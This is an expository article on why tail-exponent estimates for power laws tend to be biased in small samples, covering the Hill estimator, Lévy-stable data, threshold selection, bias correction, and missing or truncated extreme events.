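# Estimating Tail Exponents from Small Samples: Bias, Uncertainty and the Case for the Lower End of the Range

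## Power laws and what the tail exponent decides

In a power law, the chance of an event larger than a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. Researchers have fitted power laws to the battle deaths of wars, the losses from earthquakes and fires, the populations of cities and the fortunes of the very rich. Most cases in such data are small, but a few are enormous and can make up much of the total. Statisticians call the fixed power the tail exponent and usually write it as alpha. A lower alpha means a heavier tail, meaning a higher chance of enormous events. Calculating the odds of a war or flood worse than any on record requires a value for alpha, which researchers must often estimate from a few dozen events or fewer.

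In symbols, let X be the size of an event and x_min the size above which the pattern holds. The chance that an event exceeds some size x, known as the exceedance probability, is

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^alpha, for x at or above x_min.

If x_min is 1, this is x^(−alpha). This exact form is the Pareto distribution, named after Vilfredo Pareto, who studied the distribution of wealth at the end of the nineteenth century. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, a review of models for catastrophic losses, Chen and Wang (2024) use a looser definition, L(x)/x^alpha, where L(x) barely changes when x doubles, provided x is large enough. The exact form is enough for nearly everything that follows.

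### Thin tails and heavy tails

Human height has a thin tail. The tallest adult man on record, at 272 cm, was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, at 57 cm, as Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. In the 2000 census, New York, the largest American city, had about 150,000 times as many people as the smallest, a Virginia town of 52.

Doubling a threshold reduces the chance of exceeding it far more under a normal distribution than under a power law. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives the chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the mean as 0.00135 for a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes heights fairly well. For six standard deviations, the chance is about one in a billion, or about 1.4 million times smaller. Under a power law with alpha 1.5, doubling the size divides the chance by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

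For this exponent, doubling the size divides the probability of exceeding it by 2.8 at every size. An event already past 10 has a 35% chance of going past 20, and an event already past 1,000 has the same 35% chance of going past 2,000. Newman shows that power laws are the only distributions with this property, which is why people also call them scale-free. The largest event so far from a power law is therefore not close to a limit, as a record height is.

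### What alpha controls

The table gives the consequences for several values of alpha, with x_min = 1.

| Tail exponent (alpha) | Mean size | Chance of exceeding 10, per 100 events | Chance of exceeding 1,000, per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 7.9 | 50 |
| 1 | infinite | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 32 | 3,200 |

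Lowering the exponent from 1.5 to 1.2 doubles the chance of exceeding 10 and multiplies the chance of exceeding 1,000 by eight. The exponent therefore matters more for more extreme events, which are the ones people want forecasts of and the ones with the fewest data.

The means in the table are areas under the exceedance curve, since the mean of any positive quantity equals that area. Between 0 and 1 the curve equals 1, because every event is at least 1, so the area there is 1. Beyond 1 the curve is x^(−alpha), and the area under it is 1/(alpha − 1) for alpha above 1. The mean is therefore alpha/(alpha − 1). As alpha falls towards 1 the second area grows without limit, and at 1 or below the mean is infinite.

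This makes the mean very sensitive to alpha when alpha is just above 1. Lowering alpha from 3 to 2.6 moves the mean from 1.5 to about 1.6. Lowering it by the same 0.4 from 1.5 to 1.1 moves the mean from 3 to 11. The increase comes from rare, huge events. At alpha 1.5, events above 1,000 contribute about 3% of the mean. At 1.1 they contribute half of it, although only one event in 2,000 is that large.

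The formula also works from any higher starting point. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) gives the average size of events above a level u as u × alpha/(alpha − 1). At an alpha of 1.5, losses above 100 average 300, and losses above 1,000 average 3,000.

The p-th moment of X is the average of X^p. The mean is the first moment, and the variance, the usual measure of spread, depends on the second. With x_min = 1, the p-th moment is alpha/(alpha − p) when p is smaller than alpha, a formula that Taleb (2016) derives in *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws*. When p is equal to or greater than alpha, the moment is infinite. A finite mean therefore needs alpha above 1, and a finite variance needs alpha above 2. At alpha = 1.5 the mean is finite but the variance is not, so the textbook margin of error for an average, which relies on the variance, does not apply.

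Any real sample has a finite average, even when the mean of the underlying distribution is infinite. Newman explains that in this case the average of one sample is a poor guide to the average of the next. It is usually modest but occasionally vast, and it does not converge as more data are collected.

Estimates of alpha from real data fall both above and below 1. Chen and Wang collect published values of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses across eight lines of business, around 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents. A difference of a few tenths can determine whether the fitted model has a finite mean, and an infinite mean is awkward in practice because the world's money and population are finite.

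### Other ways of writing the exponent

The same power law can be reported with two different exponents. The definition above uses the exceedance probability, but many authors use the density, the curve whose area between two sizes gives the chance of an event between them. The density is proportional to x^(−(alpha + 1)), so its exponent is one higher than the tail exponent. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), a widely used guide to fitting power laws, uses alpha for the density exponent, as does Newman's review. The guide's typical range of 2 to 3 therefore corresponds to a tail exponent between 1 and 2.

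Forgetting to subtract one from a density exponent can cause a large error. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 for wars between states with at least 7,061 battle deaths. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) reports the same figure from 51 wars between 1823 and 2003 and defines it through the density. The tail exponent is therefore 0.53, although the reported figure looks almost identical to the 1.5 in the table.

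The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths in the same data, was about 2,360 times the threshold. With a tail exponent of 0.53, about one in 60 of these wars would be at least that large, or an expected 0.8 among the 51. With 1.53, the chance is about one in 144,000. Mixing up the two exponents changes the probability by a factor of 2,360, the ratio of the war's size to the threshold. The error equals this ratio for an event of any size, so it grows with the size of the event.

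Extreme value statistics, the branch of the subject that deals with record highs and exceedances, uses the shape parameter xi, which equals 1/alpha. A higher xi means a heavier tail. An alpha of 1.5 is a xi of 0.67, and the mean is infinite when xi is 1 or more. The practice comes from a theorem about what lies beyond a high threshold. For a very wide class of distributions, Chen and Wang explain, the excesses over the threshold approach a single family, the generalized Pareto distribution, with

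P(excess > x) = (1 + xi × x/beta)^(−1/xi),

where beta sets the scale. The attraction of xi is that it puts quite different tails on one line. Positive values are power laws, zero is a thin exponential tail, and negative values mean that sizes have a fixed upper limit. Alpha covers only the positive part.

### Taking logarithms

Nearly all the mathematics of estimating alpha rests on one fact. If X follows a power law above x_min, then Y = ln(X/x_min) follows an exponential distribution with rate alpha. The proof takes one line. Y exceeds y exactly when X exceeds x_min × e^y, and putting that size into the power-law formula gives

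P(Y > y) = e^(−alpha × y).

The exponential distribution has a thin tail and all its moments are finite. Its mean is 1/alpha and its variance is 1/alpha² (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). With alpha at 1.5, the logarithms have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.67. An event of size 1,000 is a hundred times as large as an event of size 10, but its logarithm is only three times as large, at 6.9 against 2.3. A single giant event can therefore dominate the average of the sizes but has much less effect on the average of the logarithms. Estimating alpha is thus the same problem as estimating the parameter of an exponential distribution, an equivalence that *Robust Estimation of the Tail Index of a Single Parameter Pareto Distribution* (2024) uses.

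The fact also works in reverse, which gives some idea of where power laws come from. Taleb considers an epidemic whose death toll grows exponentially. If total growth (the growth rate multiplied by the time) varies across epidemics according to an exponential distribution, the death tolls follow a power law. Total growth then has a thin tail, but a small error in forecasting it can produce a very large error in the predicted number of deaths.

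### From a few events to a forecast

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman point out that few quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Usually only the larger values do, and x_min is the threshold where an analyst judges that the pattern begins. For a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, the contract may supply the threshold, because the reinsurer pays only for claims above an agreed amount. Elsewhere the analyst has to choose a threshold high enough to exclude events that do not follow the power law but low enough to leave sufficient data. The threshold of 7,061 battle deaths keeps 51 of the 95 interstate wars in the data.

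Once the threshold is fixed, sizes can be expressed as multiples of it, so setting x_min to 1 loses no generality. The power law remains an assumption even above the threshold. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested 24 data sets that others had described as power laws. They ruled out the power law for some and could conclude only that the rest were consistent with it.

An analyst who sees ten events above a threshold of 1, from a process whose true exponent is 1.5, might calculate a point estimate (a single best value) for alpha of 1.3 or 2.1. Newman tested the usual estimation formula on a million artificial events with this same tail exponent (2.5 in his notation) and recovered it to within 0.002. For ten events, his formula for the typical error, alpha divided by the square root of the number of events, gives about 0.47. An estimate anywhere from 1 to 2 would therefore be unremarkable, but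 the chance of an event exceeding 1,000 is a thousand times higher if alpha is 1 than if it is 2.

A plug-in forecast treats the point estimate as if it were the true value. Suppose the estimated exponent is 1.5 and an analyst needs a safety limit that only one event in a thousand will exceed. The plug-in limit is 1,000^(1/1.5) = 100. If the true exponent is 1.2, about four events in a thousand will exceed that limit.

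Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, describe the same difficulty for flood defences, stocks held against supply failures and the capital that keeps insurers solvent. Each is set at a level meant to keep the chance of failure low, but error in the parameters can leave that chance higher than intended.

Taleb recommends a plug-in method for the mean, in which alpha is estimated first and the mean is calculated from it. He is comparing this with the plain average of the data, which is usually too low for heavy-tailed quantities because the rare giant events are missing from the sample. A plug-in forecast can improve on that average and still leave out the uncertainty in alpha.

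A point estimate can be wrong because of scatter or bias. If a thousand analysts each estimated the exponent from their own ten events, all from the process whose true exponent is 1.5, their estimates would scatter. The bias is the gap between the average of those estimates and 1.5. Luck can bring one analyst close to 1.5 even with a badly biased method, or far from it with an unbiased one. But for a regulator or an insurer who uses the same method year after year, the bias won't average out, and an estimate that tends to be too high makes disasters look rarer than they are.

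The remaining questions are which way estimates of alpha err when events are few and what should replace the plug-in forecast. The replacement could use the lowest plausible exponent, average over all plausible exponents, or do something else.

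## Why exponent estimates from small samples tend to run high

For a pure power law with a known threshold, the usual estimate of alpha is too high on average, by an amount that can be calculated exactly. Most real data follow a power law only roughly above any threshold, which adds an error that can be much larger and can go in either direction.

### The exact bias for a pure power law

Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a distribution, chooses the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable. The density of a power law at size x is (alpha/x_min) × (x/x_min)^(−(alpha + 1)). Multiplying the densities of n events and taking the logarithm gives

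ln(likelihood) = n ln(alpha) − n ln(x_min) − (alpha + 1) × S,

where S is the sum of ln(x_i/x_min) over the events. Raising alpha increases the first term and lowers the last. The two effects balance where n/alpha − S = 0, so the estimate is

estimated alpha = n / S.

Clauset and colleagues trace this formula to a 1957 paper by Muniruzzaman.

Ten events above a threshold of 1, drawn from a distribution with a true exponent of 1.5, would typically have sizes of roughly 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 7.4. Their natural logarithms add up to 6.44, so the estimated exponent is 10/6.44, or 1.55. The largest event accounts for almost a third of that sum. If its size were 74 instead of 7.4, the estimate would be 1.14.

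The logarithms follow an exponential distribution with rate alpha, so S is a sum of n independent exponential variables. Such a sum has a gamma distribution with mean n/alpha. If the average of 1/S were 1 divided by the average of S, the estimate would be right on average. But the average of 1/S is alpha/(n − 1). The gamma density contains the factor s^(n − 1), and dividing by s lowers that power by one, which leaves the integral of another gamma density multiplied by alpha/(n − 1). Hence

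average estimate = alpha × n/(n − 1),

standard deviation = alpha × n / ((n − 1) × √(n − 2)).

Clauset and colleagues give the same two results for the density exponent. The table applies them to a true alpha of 1.5. The last column comes from the gamma distribution of S.

| Events above the threshold | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Samples with an estimate above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
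| 5 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 56% |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.59 | 54% |
| 20 | 1.58 | 0.37 | 53% |
| 50 | 1.53 | 0.22 | 52% |
| 100 | 1.52 | 0.15 | 51% |

Small-sample estimates run high because the estimate of alpha is the inverse of the average logarithm, and an average that is too low raises the estimate more than an average that is too high by the same amount lowers it. With ten events and a true alpha of 1.5, the average logarithm has an expected value of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.21. An average that is 0.21 too low gives an alpha of 2.19, and one that is 0.21 too high gives 1.14. The mean of those two estimates is 1.67, above the true 1.5.

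The estimate is only slightly more likely to be too high than too low. The median estimate from ten events is 1.55, close to the true value. The average is higher because the overestimates are larger than the underestimates. About 22% of samples give an estimate above 2, which would mean a finite variance, and only 7% give one below 1, which would mean an infinite mean.

Using (n − 1)/S instead of n/S removes the bias. With ten events and a true alpha of 1.5, it also lowers the standard deviation from 0.59 to 0.53. The corrected estimate equals alpha on average, but it is too low in 59% of samples. Using (n − 2)/S gives the smallest average squared error, though that estimate averages only 1.33.

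The shape parameter xi, which is 1/alpha, needs no correction, because its estimate S/n is the plain average of the logarithms and has an expected value of exactly 1/alpha. The same ten events therefore give an unbiased estimate of xi but a biased estimate of alpha. Whether the bias matters depends on how the analyst uses the estimate, and a forecast of extreme events is itself a nonlinear function of alpha.

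For ten events the scatter is about 3.5 times the bias, and this ratio grows with sample size because the bias shrinks roughly as 1/n and the scatter only as 1/√n. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take about 230 events. This scatter makes any single estimate weak evidence. Since alpha × S has a gamma distribution that does not depend on alpha, we can calculate an exact confidence interval. For the ten events listed above, the 90% interval runs from 0.84 to 2.44.

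Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 events as a rule of thumb for reliable estimates and think the bias is negligible in most practical situations. They estimate the density exponent to be accurate to about 1% at 50 events. The same absolute error is about 2% of a tail exponent of 1.5.

These formulas assume that the analyst knows the threshold or fixes it in advance. Many analysts instead use the smallest event in the sample as the threshold. One of the n logarithms is then zero, so S is a sum of only n − 1 exponential variables, and the average estimate rises to alpha × n/(n − 2). With ten events and a true alpha of 1.5, the average estimate is 1.88, and the bias is more than twice what it would be with a threshold fixed in advance. The formulas also assume complete data, and losing the largest events raises the estimate further.

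### Tails that become power laws only far out

When only the far tail follows a power law, the usual tool is the Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill proposed in 1975. The analyst sorts all N observations, keeps the k largest, and uses the next one down as the threshold. The estimate is the inverse of the average log-excess,

estimated alpha = k / [sum over the k largest of ln(x_i / x_(k+1))],

where x_(k+1) is the (k + 1)th largest observation. If the tail above that point is an exact power law, this is the maximum-likelihood estimate again, with k in place of n and the same bias of alpha/(k − 1).

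Choosing k is another way of choosing the threshold, because a smaller k means a higher threshold with fewer events above it. Analysts often draw a Hill plot, a graph of the estimate against k, and look for a stretch where it levels off. Others use a fixed rule, such as taking the largest tenth or the largest √N observations, which Clauset and colleagues describe as common in quantitative finance. Some Hill plots, which statisticians call Hill horror plots, never level off. Liang and Nolde (2026), in *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models*, draw one from 500 simulated observations with a true alpha of 5, and it has no flat stretch that would lead an analyst to the right value.

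Two made-up cases show how the direction of the error comes about. Suppose that half of all events come from a power law with alpha 1.5 and half from one with alpha 3, both starting at 1. Then

P(X > x) = ½ x^(−1.5) + ½ x^(−3).

For very large events, the second term is negligible and the tail exponent is 1.5. But the average logarithm of all the events is 0.5, halfway between 0.67 and 0.33, so an analyst who uses all of them estimates an exponent of 2. Using just the events above 10 gives 1.52, but only 1.6% of events are that large, so an analyst would need about 600 events to expect ten above 10.

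The estimate is too low for P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x), a member of the generalized Pareto family with a true alpha of 1. Even with unlimited data, a threshold of 1, which keeps half the events, gives 0.72, and a threshold of 9, which keeps a tenth of them, gives 0.95. The estimates are low because the curve falls more slowly at moderate sizes than it does far out in the tail, and they rise towards 1 as the threshold increases.

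Both cases fit the form C × x^(−alpha) × (1 + D × x^(−c)), with c positive. The second-order term, D × x^(−c), fades as x grows. If D is positive, as in the mixture, extra moderate events make the curve steeper than its final slope, so the estimate of alpha is too high. If D is negative, the estimate is too low. D can have either sign in a heavy-tailed distribution.

Statisticians usually write the same result in terms of xi. As Henriques-Rodrigues, Caeiro and Gomes (2026), in *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators*, set it out, the Hill estimate of xi is approximately

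xi + (xi/√k) × Z + A(N/k)/(1 − rho),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The middle term is the scatter and the last is the bias. The function A shrinks as the threshold rises, at a speed that depends on rho, a number that is zero or negative. A rho close to zero means that the tail takes a very long time to settle. A positive A makes xi too high and therefore alpha too low. For the curve 1/(1 + x), A is k/N and rho is −1, so using the top tenth gives a bias of 0.1/2 = 0.05 in xi. The exact figure is 0.054.

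By this formula, the squared error for that curve is about 1/k + (k/2N)², which is smallest when k is the cube root of 2N². That is 17 out of 50 observations, or 126 out of 1,000. At that k, the bias is about 0.7 times the standard deviation whatever the sample size, whereas in a pure power law it becomes trivial relative to the standard deviation as data accumulate. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues simulated the same family and found that, at the k with the smallest error, the average Hill estimate of xi was 1.16 with 50 observations and 1.06 with 1,000. The formula gives 1.17 and 1.06.

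### Lévy-stable data: a true 1.8 that looks like 3

The best-known overestimates involve Lévy-stable distributions, the only possible limits for properly scaled sums of many independent terms from the same distribution. The normal distribution is the one with a stability parameter of 2. All the others have a parameter below 2 and power-law tails whose exponent equals that parameter. Some economists have used stable distributions to model asset returns, reasoning that a price change is the sum of many small effects. Others rejected the model because they estimated tail exponents of around 3, which no stable distribution can have.

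In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, Weron tested whether that rejection was sound by simulating stable data with known exponents. In samples of 10,000, a true exponent of 1.8 was estimated as 2.8 to 2.9 with the Hill estimator and 2.89 with a straight line fitted to the tail on logarithmic axes. A true exponent of 1.95 was estimated as above 4 with either method. The Hill plot for 1.8 was flat between about the 200th and 400th largest observations, where an analyst would normally read off the exponent, but the estimate there was about 2.85. The estimate was close to 1.8 only when it used fewer than 50 of the largest observations. For 1.95, no number of observations gave an accurate estimate.

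Estimates run high because the power law covers so little of the distribution when alpha is close to 2. For large x, the chance of exceeding x is C × x^(−alpha). The formula Weron gives for C makes it 0.20 at an alpha of 1.5, 0.09 at 1.8 and 0.02 at 1.95, and it reaches zero at 2, where the distribution is normal. Just below 2, most of the data therefore resemble a bell curve, whose tail falls faster than any power law, and the true tail appears only at the very end. Between the two, the data look straight on logarithmic axes, but the slope is too steep. Even with a million observations, Weron found this temporary slope, at 2.95, and saw the real one only in the top 0.5% or less, where the estimate was 1.83.

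The error depends strongly on the true exponent. For stable data with an alpha of 1.5, the Hill estimate from 10,000 observations was 1.5 to 1.6, and for an alpha of 1 it was 1.0 to 1.1. An estimate near 1.5 is therefore less suspect on these grounds than one near 3. These results come from single simulated samples, not averages over many.

Weron reanalysed a published series of one-minute changes in the S&P 500, for which the original researchers had reported exponents of 2.95 and 2.75. At the most extreme falls the curve flattened, and a rough line through that part had a slope below 2. This is consistent with a stable distribution, but a few extreme points on a logarithmic plot are weak evidence. Weron says that the result does not show that returns are stable. A true exponent of 3 remains possible. But the simulations undermine the inference that an estimate of 3 means a true exponent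 above 2. Taleb has since used them to argue for low exponents more generally.

An analyst who trusts the stable model can fit it to the whole data set, which uses far more observations than the tail alone. But DuMouchel (1983), in *Estimating the Stable Index α in Order to Measure Tail Thickness*, showed that if the data are not stable, the fitted parameter is not a robust measure of how fast the tail falls.

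Barunik and Vacha (2012), in *Monte Carlo-Based Tail Exponent Estimator*, simulated 1,000 series for each exponent from 1.1 to 2, at lengths from 1,000 to a million observations. They concluded that the Hill estimator needs at least a million observations from a stable distribution. With 100,000 observations and k limited to the top 1%, they could not statistically distinguish exponents of 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 from one another.

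The rule of thumb of 50 refers to events in the part of the data that already follows a power law, while the million is the whole data set, of which only a small part is useful. Barunik and Vacha came within 5% of a true alpha of 1.5 when they used the top 0.15% to 0.25% of the data, or 1,500 to 2,500 observations. There is no particular reason to think that the sizes of wars or floods are Lévy-stable, so estimating their exponents doesn't necessarily require a million observations. But the result shows how far out in the tail a power law can begin, and the top 0.25% of a record of 95 wars is less than one war.

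Barunik and Vacha use simulation to account for the bias. For every exponent from 1.01 to 2, in steps of 0.01, they simulate 1,000 stable samples of the same length as the real data and record the average Hill estimate for each k from the top 1% to the top 20% of observations. Their estimate is the exponent whose simulated curve lies closest to the observed one. In tests with a true alpha of 1.5, the estimates averaged 1.49, and 95% of them fell between 1.35 and 1.63. They report that the method works with as few as 1,000 observations. This precision depends on assuming that the entire distribution is stable, so DuMouchel's objection applies in full.

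### Methods and data that make alpha too low

Many researchers still estimate alpha by ranking the events from largest to smallest, regressing the logarithm of the rank on the logarithm of the size, and taking the slope. In small samples this estimate is usually too low, because the largest event tends to be too large for its rank. With ten events and a true alpha of 1.5, rank 1 corresponds to an exceedance probability of 1 in 10, which implies a size of 4.6. But the largest of ten events is typically about 7, because the logarithm of its size averages 1.95. The top point therefore lies too far to the right, which flattens the fitted line.

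Gabaix and Ibragimov (2007), in *Rank-1/2*, propose subtracting one half from each rank before taking logarithms. The largest of ten events then corresponds to a probability of 1 in 20 and a size of 7.4, much nearer to where it usually falls. For ten events whose logarithms lie exactly at their expected values, the plain regression gives an alpha of 1.24 and the corrected one gives 1.55. Gabaix and Ibragimov prove that one half is the best shift and that it removes the leading part of the bias. They also show that standard regression software gives the wrong error bar, and that the true standard error is about alpha × √(2/n). For ten events this is 0.67, against 0.47 from the equivalent large-sample formula for maximum likelihood. Even after the correction, the regression is about 40% noisier than n/S.

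Fitting a line to a histogram is much worse. Clauset and colleagues tried it on 10,000 artificial events with a tail exponent of 1.5 and, using bins of constant width, got an estimate of 0.39. Most bins in the far tail are empty or hold a single event, and the single events flatten the fitted line. Rácz, Ruppert and Filip (2020), in *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes*, a study of rare, extremely bright pulses of light, found that this naive method performs best with only two bins. The rank regression came within 0.02 of the true exponent in the test by Clauset and colleagues, but its error bar was misleading. One version gave 1.4869 ± 0.0003, which is more than 40 standard errors from 1.5.

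A different problem arises when the data do not follow a power law. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, can produce very large events, but its tail steadily steepens and has no finite exponent, as Rácz and colleagues note. Any finite estimate of alpha is therefore too low for the far tail.

One of the test cases in Clauset and colleagues is a lognormal whose logarithms have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2, observed above 15. The local slope of its exceedance curve is about 0.85 at a size of 15, 1.8 at 1,000 and 2.9 at 100,000. With plenty of data, applying n/S to everything above 15 would give an alpha of 1.03. The fitted power law would overestimate the chance of an event at least 1,000 times the threshold by a factor of about 60.

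Small samples cannot reveal this mistake. Clauset and colleagues test a power law by measuring how far the data lie from the fitted curve, then simulating many data sets from that curve and counting how many lie even further from their own fits. They reject the power law if fewer than one in ten do. With 100 observations or fewer, the test on average did not reject the power law for either the lognormal data or data from a thin-tailed exponential distribution. Comparing the power-law fit directly with the alternative's fit works better because the result can be "undecided". This reduced outright errors to a few per thousand, though the result for small samples is usually undecided.

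### Choosing the threshold from the data

Clauset and colleagues choose the threshold, x_min, by trying each observed size in turn. For each candidate, they estimate alpha from the events above it and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of those events and that of the fitted power law. They then choose the candidate with the smallest distance. The distance tends to be large when the candidate is too low, because some of the events included do not follow the power law, and when it is too high, because so few events remain that chance alone worsens the fit.

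They tested the effect of a wrong threshold on 5,000 artificial data sets of 2,500 events each, with a power law above 100, a tail exponent of 1.5 and an exponential curve below. The average estimate moved away from the true exponent quickly when the assumed threshold was below 100 and only slowly when it was above. An analyst in doubt should therefore choose a slightly higher threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule already tends to do this. A rival method based on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises models for each extra parameter, tends to choose low thresholds.

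Choosing the threshold this way takes a lot of data, which is a problem for small samples. In the same kind of test, which they designed to be hard, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 events above the true threshold for good results, roughly 20 times the 51 interstate wars. With so few events, the smallest gap can occur at a particular threshold by luck. The formulas for the scatter of n/S leave out that luck because they treat the threshold as fixed. Clauset and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing new data sets at random from the observed events and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of threshold, perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results then reflects both the scatter of n/S and the uncertainty in the threshold.

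### What bias correction achieves

Another approach is to keep many observations and subtract the second-order bias. *Tail-Index Estimates in Small Samples* (2001), a paper on financial returns, corrected the Hill estimator in small samples by taking a weighted average of its estimates over different thresholds. Newer methods estimate the bias term itself.

Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues start from a correction that multiplies the Hill estimate of xi by

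1 − [beta/(1 − rho)] × (N/k)^rho,

where beta measures the size of the second-order term. They estimate beta and rho from a larger share of the data than they use for xi. To this they add nonlinear variants, which also reduce some of the smaller bias terms without needing further parameters. They simulated 2,500 samples at each size from 50 to 5,000, from four families of heavy-tailed distributions. In all four the uncorrected estimate of xi is too high, so the correction raises alpha.

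With 50 observations, the best variant reduced the typical error (the root mean squared error) by 17% to 38%, depending on the family. With 5,000 observations from a Burr distribution, a common model for insurance losses and river flows, the reduction was about 70%. The methods therefore help most when data are plentiful. With 50 observations, even the best variant had a typical error of 23% to 27% of xi, compared with 14% for 50 events from a pure power law with a known threshold. The simulations also understate the error each method would have in practice, because the researchers picked the k with the smallest error, which requires knowing the true answer. No variant was best for all four families.

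Their example with real data shows how much the estimate depends on the method. For 5,844 daily flows of the Whiteadder, a river in Britain, the plain Hill estimate of xi was 0.55, and the corrected versions ranged from 0.475 to 0.565. These values put alpha between 1.8 and 2.1, a range that includes 2, the boundary between infinite and finite variance.

Liang and Nolde consider estimates of rho too unstable, so they set it to −1. They estimate the bias and xi together from the gaps between successive log sizes, without assuming a particular distribution for the gaps. In large samples, their estimate has four times the variance of the Hill estimator at the same k, but the bias correction makes up for this by allowing a larger k. In 1,000 simulated samples of 500 observations, their estimate had the lowest overall error at moderate k when the true rho was between −1 and −0.5. Its 95% confidence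 intervals also contained the true value about as often as they should, while intervals around the Hill estimate missed it far too often. When rho was closer to zero, the new intervals also became too narrow.

Liang and Nolde also analysed the sizes of 2,785 distinct files that Boston University users requested over the internet, in data from 1994. The Hill plot levelled off at a xi of 1.30 (alpha 0.77), and the corrected estimate was 1.10 (alpha 0.91). The corrected value fit the largest tenth of the files more closely. Both values imply an infinite mean, so the correction matters less here than it would for an alpha just above 1.

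Both teams worked with at least 50 observations in total, and usually with hundreds. Ten events above a threshold are too few to estimate alpha well, let alone beta and rho.

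## What missing and unseen events do to the estimate

The formulas for bias and scatter assume that the record includes every event above the threshold at its true size, but real records have gaps. Missing large events make the estimate of alpha too high, and missing small ones make it too low. Errors in the recorded sizes can push it either way. Even a complete record lacks the large events that have yet to happen, and their absence affects the mean more than anything else.

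### Missing large events

Suppose ten events above a threshold of 1 give an estimated exponent of 1.5. Their logarithms add up to 6.67, of which the largest event typically contributes 1.95. If that event is missing, the other nine logarithms add up to 4.71, and the estimate rises to 1.91. For the ten events listed in the previous section, removing the largest (7.4) raises the estimate from 1.55 to 2.03.

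Knowing that a larger event happened, even without knowing its size, removes most of the error caused by leaving it out. Statisticians call such an event censored. The maximum-likelihood estimate then counts only the nine events of known size in the numerator, but adds the logarithm of the largest known size to S a second time for the censored event. In the example this gives 9/(4.43 + 1.25), or 1.58. A historian who knows only that there was one more war, worse than all the others, can therefore supply nearly all the information the estimate needs.

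If nobody knows that events are missing, the error depends on the fraction lost. Let f be the fraction of events above the threshold that is missing from the top. In a pure power law, those events have logarithms above ln(1/f)/alpha, and on average they exceed that value by a further 1/alpha. Subtracting them from the total and averaging over the remaining events gives

estimated xi ≈ xi × [1 − f × ln(1/f)/(1 − f)],

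where xi is 1/alpha. With a true alpha of 1.5 and plenty of data, the estimate of alpha tends to 1.57 if the largest 1% of events are missing, to 2.02 if the largest 10% are missing, and to 4.9 if half are.

The same formula applies when a record omits all events above a fixed limit. If the limit is L times the threshold, the missing fraction f is L^(−alpha). With a true alpha of 1 and a limit of 10 times the threshold, f is 0.1 and the estimate tends to 1.34, which is 34% too high. With a limit of 100 times the threshold, it tends to 1.05. The error is also smaller when the tail is thinner, because fewer events exceed the limit. With a true alpha of 1.5 and a limit of 10 times the threshold, the estimate tends to 1.69, which is 13% too high.

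Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values*, derive a more general form of this formula, which depends on how many observations the Hill estimator uses and how many are missing. Their examples of missing large values include earthquakes, fires and floods that are hard to measure, and very large claims that a reinsurer covers and the insurer leaves out of its data.

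They also simulated 1,000 observations with an alpha of 0.5 and removed the 100 largest to see how the Hill plot changed. The plot of xi had been jagged with a fairly level stretch, and it became a smooth curve that rose throughout. By the formula, the 100 largest remaining values would give an alpha estimate of 1.6, and all 900 would give 0.67. The curve is smooth because most of the noise in a Hill plot comes from the few largest values. In a power law, the difference between the logarithms of the largest and second-largest values averages 1/alpha, while the difference between the 101st and 102nd averages about a hundredth of that.

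Zou and colleagues use the shape of the curve to estimate the number of missing values together with alpha. They developed the method after a smooth, rising plot for the follower counts of 76 million users of Google+, a former social network, suggested that the data left out some of the most-followed accounts. As a check, an analyst can delete more of the largest values and see whether the estimate of alpha changes. Ten events are too few to form a useful curve, so the method cannot help with a sample that small.

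*Layered Hill estimator for extreme data in clusters* (2024) builds an estimator from clusters of extreme values. Its simulations compare this estimator with the Hill estimator after deleting some of the most extreme points. In one case, the number of deleted points is a quarter of the number the Hill estimator then uses. By the formula above, this would produce a Hill estimate of 2.5 when the true alpha is 1.5. The layered estimator was considerably more robust to such deletions, but it again requires enough data to form clusters.

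### Truncated tails

Some quantities have a real upper limit. A reinsurance contract caps the loss from a single event, and a common file system allows no file larger than 4 gigabytes. Analysts describe such quantities with a truncated power law, which follows the usual formula up to the limit and then stops or falls away quickly. In *Understanding Heavy Tails in a Bounded World*, Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010) asked when such data still behave as if heavy-tailed, and whether the Hill estimator can find the exponent.

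In their model, events that would have exceeded the limit land on it or slightly beyond it. This biases the estimate less than dropping them would. With a true alpha of 1 and a limit of 10 times the threshold, the estimate tends to 1.11, compared with 1.34 if those events are dropped.

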